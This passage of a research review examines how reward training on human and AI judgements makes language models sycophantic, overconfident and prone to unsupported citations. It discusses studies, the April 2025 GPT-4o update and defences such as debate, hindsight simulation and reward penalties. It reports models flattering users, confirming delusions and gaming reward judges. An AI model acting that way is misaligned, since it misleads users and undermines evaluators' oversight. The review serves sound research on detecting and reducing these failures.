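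A likely explanation is that the audiences were deciding different things. Customers choosing a product for themselves hope that it will suit them, and an assistant that confirms this hope gets its reward before they find out otherwise. Readers of a post about a distant bombing have no such hope, so an alarming detail can hold their attention without any loss to them. This would fit the evidence that people notice and remember negative and threatening information. Voters fall somewhere in between, and a campaign can reassure them about its own candidate and alarm them about the opponent.

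The evidence for reassurance is much stronger than the evidence for alarm, which consists mainly of individual examples. It comes from thousands of shopping conversations with a known right answer, though the customers were simulated. El and Zou counted disinformation without recording whether it made the news sound better or worse, and Llama's posts contained less of it after training. The subject matter also pushed the results in opposite directions from the start, since sellers praise their goods and much of the news is bad. In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues measured only claims about the cheapest product, so they would have missed an assistant that falsely criticized the two more expensive ones.

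In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators had no stake in the answers, and the falsehoods were those that made the argument look well supported. They were generally neither comforting nor frightening. The laboratory experiments on belief suggested this pattern for paid annotators.

A direct comparison would use the same facts for every audience. A researcher could take reports on the side effects of common medicines and train one model on ratings from people about to take those medicines, a second on likes from people scrolling through posts, and a third on annotators' judgments. If the audience's stake determines the direction of a model's errors, the first model should understate the risks and the second should exaggerate them. The third should err in both directions about equally often and cite more invented studies than the other two.

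## What preference data and deployed chatbots show

Most of the training experiments used small models, and several used simulated audiences. Commercial developers train much larger models on the judgements of real people, and some of those judgements are public. Preference datasets and deployed chatbots can't isolate causes as experiments can, but they show which features win approval in practice. One case also shows what happened when a company added users' ratings to its training signals.

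### What wins a comparison

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed hh-rlhf, a dataset from Anthropic in which evaluators chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a regression:

P(evaluators prefer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

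Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how strongly evaluators favor that feature when the others are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in score broken down into features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it was not fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. Truthfulness helped too. No feature changed the probability of a win by more than about six percentage points. Moving from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, about half the gap assumed for agreement in the earlier worked example.

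This regression doesn't separate answers that match a user's belief because the belief is true from answers that match it for other reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two in 2026, using hh-rlhf and two other datasets. The table gives the lead of the more agreeable answer over the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
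|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the preference for agreement nearly disappears when a moral or interpersonal claim is invalid, so part of what Sharma and colleagues found was probably approval of justified agreement. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference persists and voters judge answers to their own questions. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that such judges reward sycophancy more, but the datasets also differ in their models, questions and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when most claims in a dataset are valid, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, and a model trained on their ratings may still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

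### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also compared true and false answers directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They then had a model write answers that agreed with the user. To make these as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 per prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. In the answer about the sun, the model claimed that filters on NASA's cameras make it look white.

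The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the convincing falsehood above a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the falsehood, so much of the falsehood's success against the bare correction must have come from giving reasons, as the theory of vigilance would predict. For the misconceptions that Claude 2 found most plausible, the falsehood still beat the explained correction 45% of the time.

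Five people without internet access also judged each falsehood against the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had not written the prompts, so nobody was flattering them, and their mistakes are better evidence that evaluators accept plausible errors than that they enjoy agreement.

The reward model did favour truth on average. When the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers, the share of sycophantic answers fell. But for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A perfect judge would have left about 25%, the share of those prompts for which the model had written no truthful answer.

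### Assertive wording

Laboratory experiments found that people believe confident answers more. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confidence also hides errors from evaluators. They told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, without showing evaluators these instructions. The evaluators marked errors in each answer and were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also examined a subset of the answers themselves.

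| Instruction to the model | Evaluators found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

(The figures exclude answers in which the model refused to help.)

Evaluators reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers' error rates are rough, because their subset had only about 60 answers in each style, and they concede that their own judgements were not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. That explains why they contained fewer errors, but not why evaluators reported more.

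Other evaluators rated the overall quality of answers, and refusing a reasonable request lowered their ratings far more than a factual error did. A model trained on these ratings would therefore do better to guess than to refuse. Assertiveness and quality ratings correlated at 0.68, although good answers may just sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than one of Cohere's models at the same rated quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

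Both papers first appeared in 2023, and current models would avoid many of the model errors they describe. Evaluators have probably changed less, because checking an unfamiliar claim still takes time.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Some newer chatbots search the web and link to their sources, which should make checking easier. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from such systems and found that people preferred answers with more citations. To test whether the sources' content mattered, the researchers used a language model to compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations.

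Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as citations that supported the claim they were attached to (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). A standard increase in either kind would raise an answer's share of the vote from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

This evidence is correlational, and answers with more links may have been better in other ways. An irrelevant citation also does not make a claim false. Often the model had cited a loosely related page or drawn a conclusion slightly different from the source's. Still, the result resembles the open-access example, in which fabricated statistics persuaded the evaluator. It differs from Biswas and Lin's finding that users questioned answers more when the answers invoked an authority, but few of those answers included a web address. A visible link may reassure people more than a phrase such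 as "research shows".

Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, so the voters were not choosing at random. Length influenced votes less when users wanted a quick fact, with a coefficient of 0.16 compared with 0.33 overall. But Miroyan and colleagues classed only about a fifth of prompts as simple factual lookups, so most votes concerned analysis, recommendations and other answers that are harder to check.

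### Style in public rankings

Votes like these also produce public rankings of models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. After controlling for which models wrote the answers, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in bold type went with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in variety of vocabulary went with 17% higher odds. The figure for length was 8%, but length overlaps with other features, so its effect is hard to isolate.

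The association between bold type and winning fell from 16% to 3% when the user had sent more than one message before voting, while the association for varied vocabulary barely changed. One possible reason is that people notice bold type at a glance but notice vocabulary only by reading. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may also have had different questions or aims.

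Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, the site's own style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Adjusting the ranking for style lowered its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. The correlation was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be due to chance. If style only misled voters, the adjustment should have raised the correlation. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that good models may also write clearer, better-organized answers, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality.

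The effects of particular features also vary between sites. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared ten models using 795 votes, lists had a larger effect than bold type or length. At Compar:IA, lists hardly mattered once the other features were accounted for. Both rankings show that style wins votes, but neither records which answers were true, so they can't show whether style helps false answers more than true ones.

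### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a deployed chatbot is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. It combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a different use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

The updated model flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

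OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

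The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the product. The new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so success in the trial showed that the training had worked, but not whether users were approving of answers that were bad for them.

The episode fits the prediction that agreement and flattery grow first when users judge answers to their own questions. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings were the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also published no figures for how often the model agreed with false claims before and after the update, so outsiders cannot compare the size of the change with the laboratory results.

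### Conversations that distort a user's view of reality

Mrinank Sharma, who led the work on misconceptions, later led *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025, without people reading them. The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users, for example by giving them false beliefs. They rated the risk of false beliefs, or "reality distortion potential", as moderate when Claude supported questionable beliefs and severe when it confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information.

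Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also grouped and summarized 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. The most common problem in these was sycophantic agreement, such as telling users that trivial coincidences proved someone was stalking them. The second most common was false precision, meaning exact answers to questions nobody could answer exactly. Outright invention was rare. The false precision fits the prediction that detail grows where the true answer is vague, but these figures cover only one period, so we can't tell from them what training had increased.

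The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. An evaluator can't look up whether a user's former partner still loves them, and the user may strongly prefer one answer.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did those in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude.

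When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They were still above average if users had come to believe something false, but well below average if users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really their own. The researchers point out that the signs of these last two harms often included regret. A user who has accepted a false belief usually doesn't know that anything went wrong, unlike one who regrets sending a message.

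A reward model can favor different answers than users do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected answers with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers. Anthropic's mix of training signals therefore seems to have offset much of the preference for such answers found in the thumbs-up data, but it didn't create a preference against them.

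### Who rates and what they notice

Few users rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose ordinary and distorting conversations each satisfy 80% of users. After an ordinary conversation, 1% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, so 67% of ratings are positive. After a distorting conversation, satisfied users feel more attached to the chatbot, and 2% of them leave a rating, the same rate as dissatisfied users. Now 80% of ratings are positive, although the share of satisfied users is the same.

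This is a serious problem for finding out what users like, but a smaller one for predicting what training will do, because a reward model learns only from the ratings it receives.

A harder problem is that Anthropic compared different conversations, not different answers to the same prompt, so the result does not measure a reward gap. People who ask Claude to confirm a suspicion may be generous raters who might also have given a thumbs-up to a tactful correction. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, so differences in subject do not explain it. But Anthropic could not observe how the same users would have rated another answer.

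Ratings also don't show whether a user noticed an error. They might approve of a false answer because it seemed true, or because they enjoyed it despite suspecting it was false. Hosking and colleagues' evaluators plainly missed errors, because their task was to report them. For thumbs-up data, the contrast between false beliefs and regretted actions suggests that many users also missed errors, but this evidence is indirect.

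*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to sycophancy research. The word describes behaviour meant to win people's approval, yet none of the studies reviewed measured how people perceived the behaviour. Researchers typically tell a model that the user holds some opinion, or ask "Are you sure?", and count how often the answer changes. When a model abandons a correct answer, the cause may be a tendency to please the user or just unreliability. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", when a study has not measured human perception.

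The objection is sound for studies that count only what models do, because they cannot show that people reward the behaviour, which is what matters for training on approval. It is weaker against the comparison of falsehoods with corrections, in which people made choices, and against the later experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain, which collected ratings. Even so, people can choose a sycophantic answer without recognizing it as sycophantic, and most of the data from deployed chatbots record only the choice.

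### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in chatbots comes from training on approval. Sharma and colleagues measured it while Anthropic was training Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, and found that two forms increased: the model more often adjusted its feedback on a text to suit the user's opinion of it, and more often repeated the user's mistakes. In one test for repeated mistakes, a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, and the model analysed it as Plath's even though it could name the true author when asked.

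But the model was sycophantic before this stage. The researchers infer that its earlier training, on ordinary text and then on example conversations, probably contributed. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already defer to a user's claims.

Training on approval can amplify sycophancy that was already present. Stronger evidence that it does not always increase sycophancy comes from two uses of Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N selection with that reward model made another version of Claude repeat users' mistakes less often, while reinforcement learning with it made Claude 2 repeat them more often. The starting models and prompts also differed, so the reward model alone does not determine the result.

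Sycophancy can also increase without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages from invented users, most of which contained a claim that deserved some challenge. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

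A chatbot that is given memory of its users may therefore become more agreeable even if nobody changes its reward. This could partly explain GPT-4o's sycophancy, since the April update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

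## Making human evaluators harder to fool

In the reading task, Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read the source passage, yet RLHF still made wrong answers more convincing to them. Access to a source helps little if an evaluator can't find the relevant sentence in three minutes. A developer can make checking easier, delay the judgement until more is known, or change who judges and what they are paid.

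### Finding the evidence for the evaluator

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The quotations always match the web page word for word. People recruited online judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate, and different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

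The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and people were more accurate than it was. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and people who saw search results and quotations were right 73.3%. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was correct, and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

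No other form of help significantly improved overall accuracy. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. They relied on the verdict too much, despite several warnings that the output could mislead them.

A developer can still use the verdicts without showing them to evaluators. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise took a majority vote among people who had seen the quotations. This procedure was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

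Written explanations can also discourage people from looking at evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants decided whether to rely on an AI system's verdict about a claim, and could click to see the evidence. They used the evidence less when the system gave a written explanation, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study. They turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed, but this doesn't protect them from a wrong explanation that sounds right.

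Verified quotations directly counter invented evidence, but they do less about irrelevant evidence, because a model can quote a real study that doesn't support its claim. The voters Miroyan and colleagues studied rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, so evaluators still have to read the quotation.

### Judging after the outcome

Evaluators cannot look up whether advice will turn out well. Liang and colleagues, who trained the shopping assistant, therefore proposed hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator learns the consequences of an answer before judging it. After the simulated customer decides whether to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, for example that the new television lacks 8K resolution. The customer then compares the service with that of another assistant, and training proceeds as usual using these judgements.

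An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Hindsight simulation instead takes the outcome from a model that is not given the conversation, so describing a product more favourably cannot change what the customer later learns about it. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation contains mistakes. But an assistant could still learn to repeat those mistakes. If the simulation wrongly shows a supplement curing colds, recommending the supplement will earn a good rating.

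The researchers tested the trained assistants on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used an assistant trained on immediate judgements and half used one trained with hindsight.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
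| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so spending $500 on a product when a suitable one was available for $400 scored 0.8. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both assistants, so a developer who measured only that would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

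The method suited this task because each purchase depended on one fact that the researchers knew. It protects better against false reassurance than against false warnings. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an assistant that scared someone away from a good product would have kept its rating. Telling the evaluator about every option could expose such a warning.

Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. On a set of tests for made-up or incorrect information, the original model averaged 0.44, the model trained with hindsight 0.50, and the model trained on immediate judgements 0.43. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed less. They fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and rose to 0.700 without it.

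### Separating the person who asks from the person who judges

Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture implies another protection, which is to have someone other than the user judge the answer to each question. That person is less likely to share the user's mistake, but may still prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kind.

The benefit of having a stranger judge answers, instead of the person who asked, depends on how common the misconception is. Suppose people who share a misconception prefer the answer that repeats it 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If the person who asked holds the misconception and also judges, the false answer wins 80% of comparisons. If a stranger judges and one person in five shares the misconception, the false answer wins 40%, so the true answer earns the higher reward. If seven in ten people share it, the false answer still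 wins 65%.

A proper test of the conjecture would send the same pairs of answers to the people who asked the questions and to strangers chosen at random. It should include questions about users' own circumstances, because a stranger may miss errors that the user would recognize.

Using several evaluators helps with mistakes that differ from person to person. In the study by Jain and colleagues, individuals judging the full set without help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 80.6%. But voting makes a shared mistake worse. If each of five independent evaluators has a 60% chance of preferring the false answer, the majority will prefer it 68% of the time.

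### Judging one claim at a time

A long answer can win approval because it sounds competent overall, or because one impressive statistic makes up for several weak points. Asking evaluators to judge each claim separately should reduce both effects. Jain and colleagues had people judge single sentences because reliable correct labels were easier to get for sentences than for whole answers. They did not compare the two ways of judging, so their results cannot show how much judging claims separately protects evaluators.

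Checking each claim would take longer. Their unassisted raters judged about 25 sentences an hour. When Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade people with information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, so checking one conversation at the raters' pace would take about an hour.

The developer also has to combine the separate judgements into one score. If the score is the share of claims that are true, a model can hide an error by adding trivial facts. An answer with one false claim out of five scores 80%, but adding 15 true claims raises the score to 95%. This score would also miss paltering, which misleads using only true statements, so evaluators would need to judge the conclusion as well as the claims.

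### Pay, time and practice

Paying evaluators for accuracy and giving them more time seem like obvious ways to prevent hurried judgements. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

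After researching GPT-4's answers, one group of participants was right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. A second group, which also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research, was right 73% of the time. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Ten other people, who never saw GPT-4's answers, were right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 main participants. That group is too small to show that hiding the model's answer helps.

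The last 39 of the 106 participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer and could take longer than 20 minutes. Their accuracy was 74 to 75%, compared with 72 to 74% for the earlier participants, and few used the extra time. The researchers also changed other instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pay.

The bonus also gave people little reason to look for errors. Accepting every answer would have earned an average of $11.25 per question. Someone whose research raised their accuracy to 85% would have earned $12.75, or $1.50 more for 20 minutes' work. A larger payment for correctly rejecting a wrong answer, with a penalty for rejecting a right one, would reward checking more directly.

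Practice may be more effective. When Jain and colleagues retested their pool of raters after the raters had gained experience, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. A developer who tests an aid on beginners therefore needs to test it again once raters have experience.

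### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks a winner. They hoped that a false argument would be harder to defend than to expose. Debate is meant to counter one-sided evidence, since each debater has a reason to mention what the other leaves out.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) provided early support for debate. The debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and selecting debaters for persuasiveness made the judge more accurate. When judges had a single adviser instead, a more skilled adviser made them less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

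Two later studies tested debate on people with existing beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the debates.

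| Study | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The single adviser did the most harm when it argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the correct one. In the COVID-19 study, those judges kept the correct answer only 49.3% of the time.

The large gain in the study by Carro and colleagues is less impressive than it looks, because judges started at 41% accuracy and tossing a coin between the two possible answers would have raised that to 50%. Weighting the judges' votes by confidence gave the best result, 65.3%, while letting judges discuss the debate added nothing.

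The single adviser is also an easy baseline to beat, because both studies assigned it the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real assistant is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than showing them the answer a modern model preferred. In another experiment, they showed half of 192 participants arguments for both answers before a conversation with a model. Overall accuracy did not significantly improve, but these participants did better on questions the model had got wrong. Evaluators most need help on those questions, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

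Debate also depends on true claims being more persuasive than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answers. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident in the truth. Participants gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

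A training signal also has to stay accurate as a model learns to exploit it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge in place of people. Without a critic, the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as training continued. When the model also learned to criticize solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited its word count. Critics may need the same limit when the judges are human, since longer explanations also make answers more believable to people.

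Even a well-designed debate may not keep up with better models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

### Asking evaluators to explain their ratings

A developer might ask for a written reason with each rating, either to make evaluators more careful or to identify careless ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) casts doubt on whether reading the reasons would identify careless ratings. Fifty people each chose the better answer in 20 pairs. For four of those pairs, they were then shown the answer they had rejected, told it was their choice, and asked to justify it.

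Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, a failure known as choice blindness, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". In other unreported swaps, participants gave reasons that matched their original choice, so some people remembered more than they said.

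Participants chose before the swap, so the experiment does not show that their choices were wrong. The page also gave them no second answer to compare. But people who can defend an answer they have just rejected can also write a plausible defence of a careless choice. Participants' explanations for unnoticed swaps were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as much time, so a developer could not have used length or time to tell them apart.

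Wu recommends having evaluators state their criteria before they choose. A developer could also ask for something another person can check, such as the source sentence that supports the answer. The experiment did not test either change.

### Accuracy reminders and inoculation

Accuracy reminders helped news readers, but they are less useful for annotators who are already told to judge accuracy. Participants in the studies by Jain and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues knew the AI could be wrong and still trusted it too much.

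Ordinary users are more like the news readers, because they are not asked whether an answer is true when they click thumbs-up. A developer could ask a random sample of users that question and see whether false answers then lose more approval than true ones. The question would not help users who cannot tell true answers from false ones.

Inoculation teaches people to recognize a misleading technique by showing them a weak example in advance. For evaluators, the example might be an invented statistic or a set of true statements that leads to a false conclusion. The training would have to make evaluators better at telling true answers from false ones, because general suspicion counts equally against both answers in a pair. A test should measure how often trained evaluators choose the true answer over the false one, including when the false one uses a technique they have not practised on.

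### Falsehoods these protections miss

None of these experiments tested a protection specifically against paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Debate is the most promising protection because an opponent can supply the missing fact. Verified quotations, however, could make paltering more convincing.

A model's agreement with a user is hard to correct when no source or later event can settle the question, such as what the user's former partner feels. An independent evaluator would have less reason to want a reassuring answer, but no better way to check it.

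Misconceptions that evaluators share with the AI systems helping them are also likely to go uncorrected, because a vote will confirm them and simulated outcomes may contain the same errors.

Finally, even an evaluator who never approved a false statement could make a model less truthful by preferring the warmer of two accurate answers. That preference could contribute to the kind of errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in warmer models.

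## Making reward models and AI judges harder to fool

Even when the evaluators are careful, a reward model or AI judge can exaggerate their remaining weaknesses or add its own. But reward models and AI judges are easier to test than people, because having them score another thousand answers costs very little.

### Testing with paired answers

A researcher can look for a weakness by writing two versions of an answer that differ in one feature and comparing their scores. The average difference across many such pairs estimates how much that feature contributes to the reward gap. The effect is harder to isolate in natural answers, because a flattering answer may also be longer or vaguer than the one it is compared with.

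Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions contained traces of rewriting. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. People slightly disliked the features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but the reward models favoured them (+0.36). Part of the cause may be the training data, since a small imbalance there can become a strong preference in the reward model. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%.

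Disagreement with people is a poor measure of credulity, however, because a reward model that copied its evaluators perfectly would never disagree with them but would have all their weaknesses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) varied both whether an answer was right and whether it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", then compared the scores from five public reward models. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they often scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one.

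To test whether reward models favour agreeing with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. One sided with users 99.6% of the time when they were right and 58% of the time when they were wrong, so testing it only with correct users would have made it look nearly perfect.

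The length test shows that correcting a bias can go too far. An older reward model favoured long solutions to mathematics problems. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, gave long solutions lower scores, so a short wrong solution could beat a long correct one.

Testing whether citations fool a reward model or AI judge requires four versions of each answer, pairing a true or false claim with a real or invented citation. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built 220,564 prompts with this design. Adding a citation, real or invented, increased hallucination in the seven language models they tested. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. The journal's prestige hardly mattered. These models were responding to claims rather than scoring answers, but the same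 design would show whether a reward model gives credit for an invented citation.

### The smallest penalty that stops agreement growing

Once a developer has found a reward gap in favour of agreement, the obvious correction is to subtract something from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate how much. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × score) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its other answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from the agreeing answers' scores multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), so the odds stay where they started if

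m₁ × exp(−βλ) = m₀

Solving for λ, and allowing for cases in which training would reduce agreement anyway, gives

λ* = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)}

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a base policy agrees with the user's error in 30% of its answers. Half of these agreeing answers score 2 and half score 0, while every correction scores 1. The average scores are equal, so the reward gap is zero, but agreement still grows because the best agreeing answers beat every correction.

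| Optimization pressure | Agreement without a penalty | Penalty that keeps it at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 40% | 0.43 |
| β = 3 | 81% | 0.77 |

The right penalty therefore depends on how hard the developer intends to train. A penalty of 0.43 would hold agreement at 30% when β = 1, but agreement would reach 54% when β = 3.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training with the penalty λ* produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so the reward model's other preferences, such as for clear writing, still determine which agreeing answers and which corrections do best. But the penalty only prevents agreement from becoming more frequent, so if the base policy agrees too often, the trained policy will too.

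Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the average level of agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false and needs a program that can recognize agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment as evidence that the general approach works.

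### Penalties based on the reward model's activations

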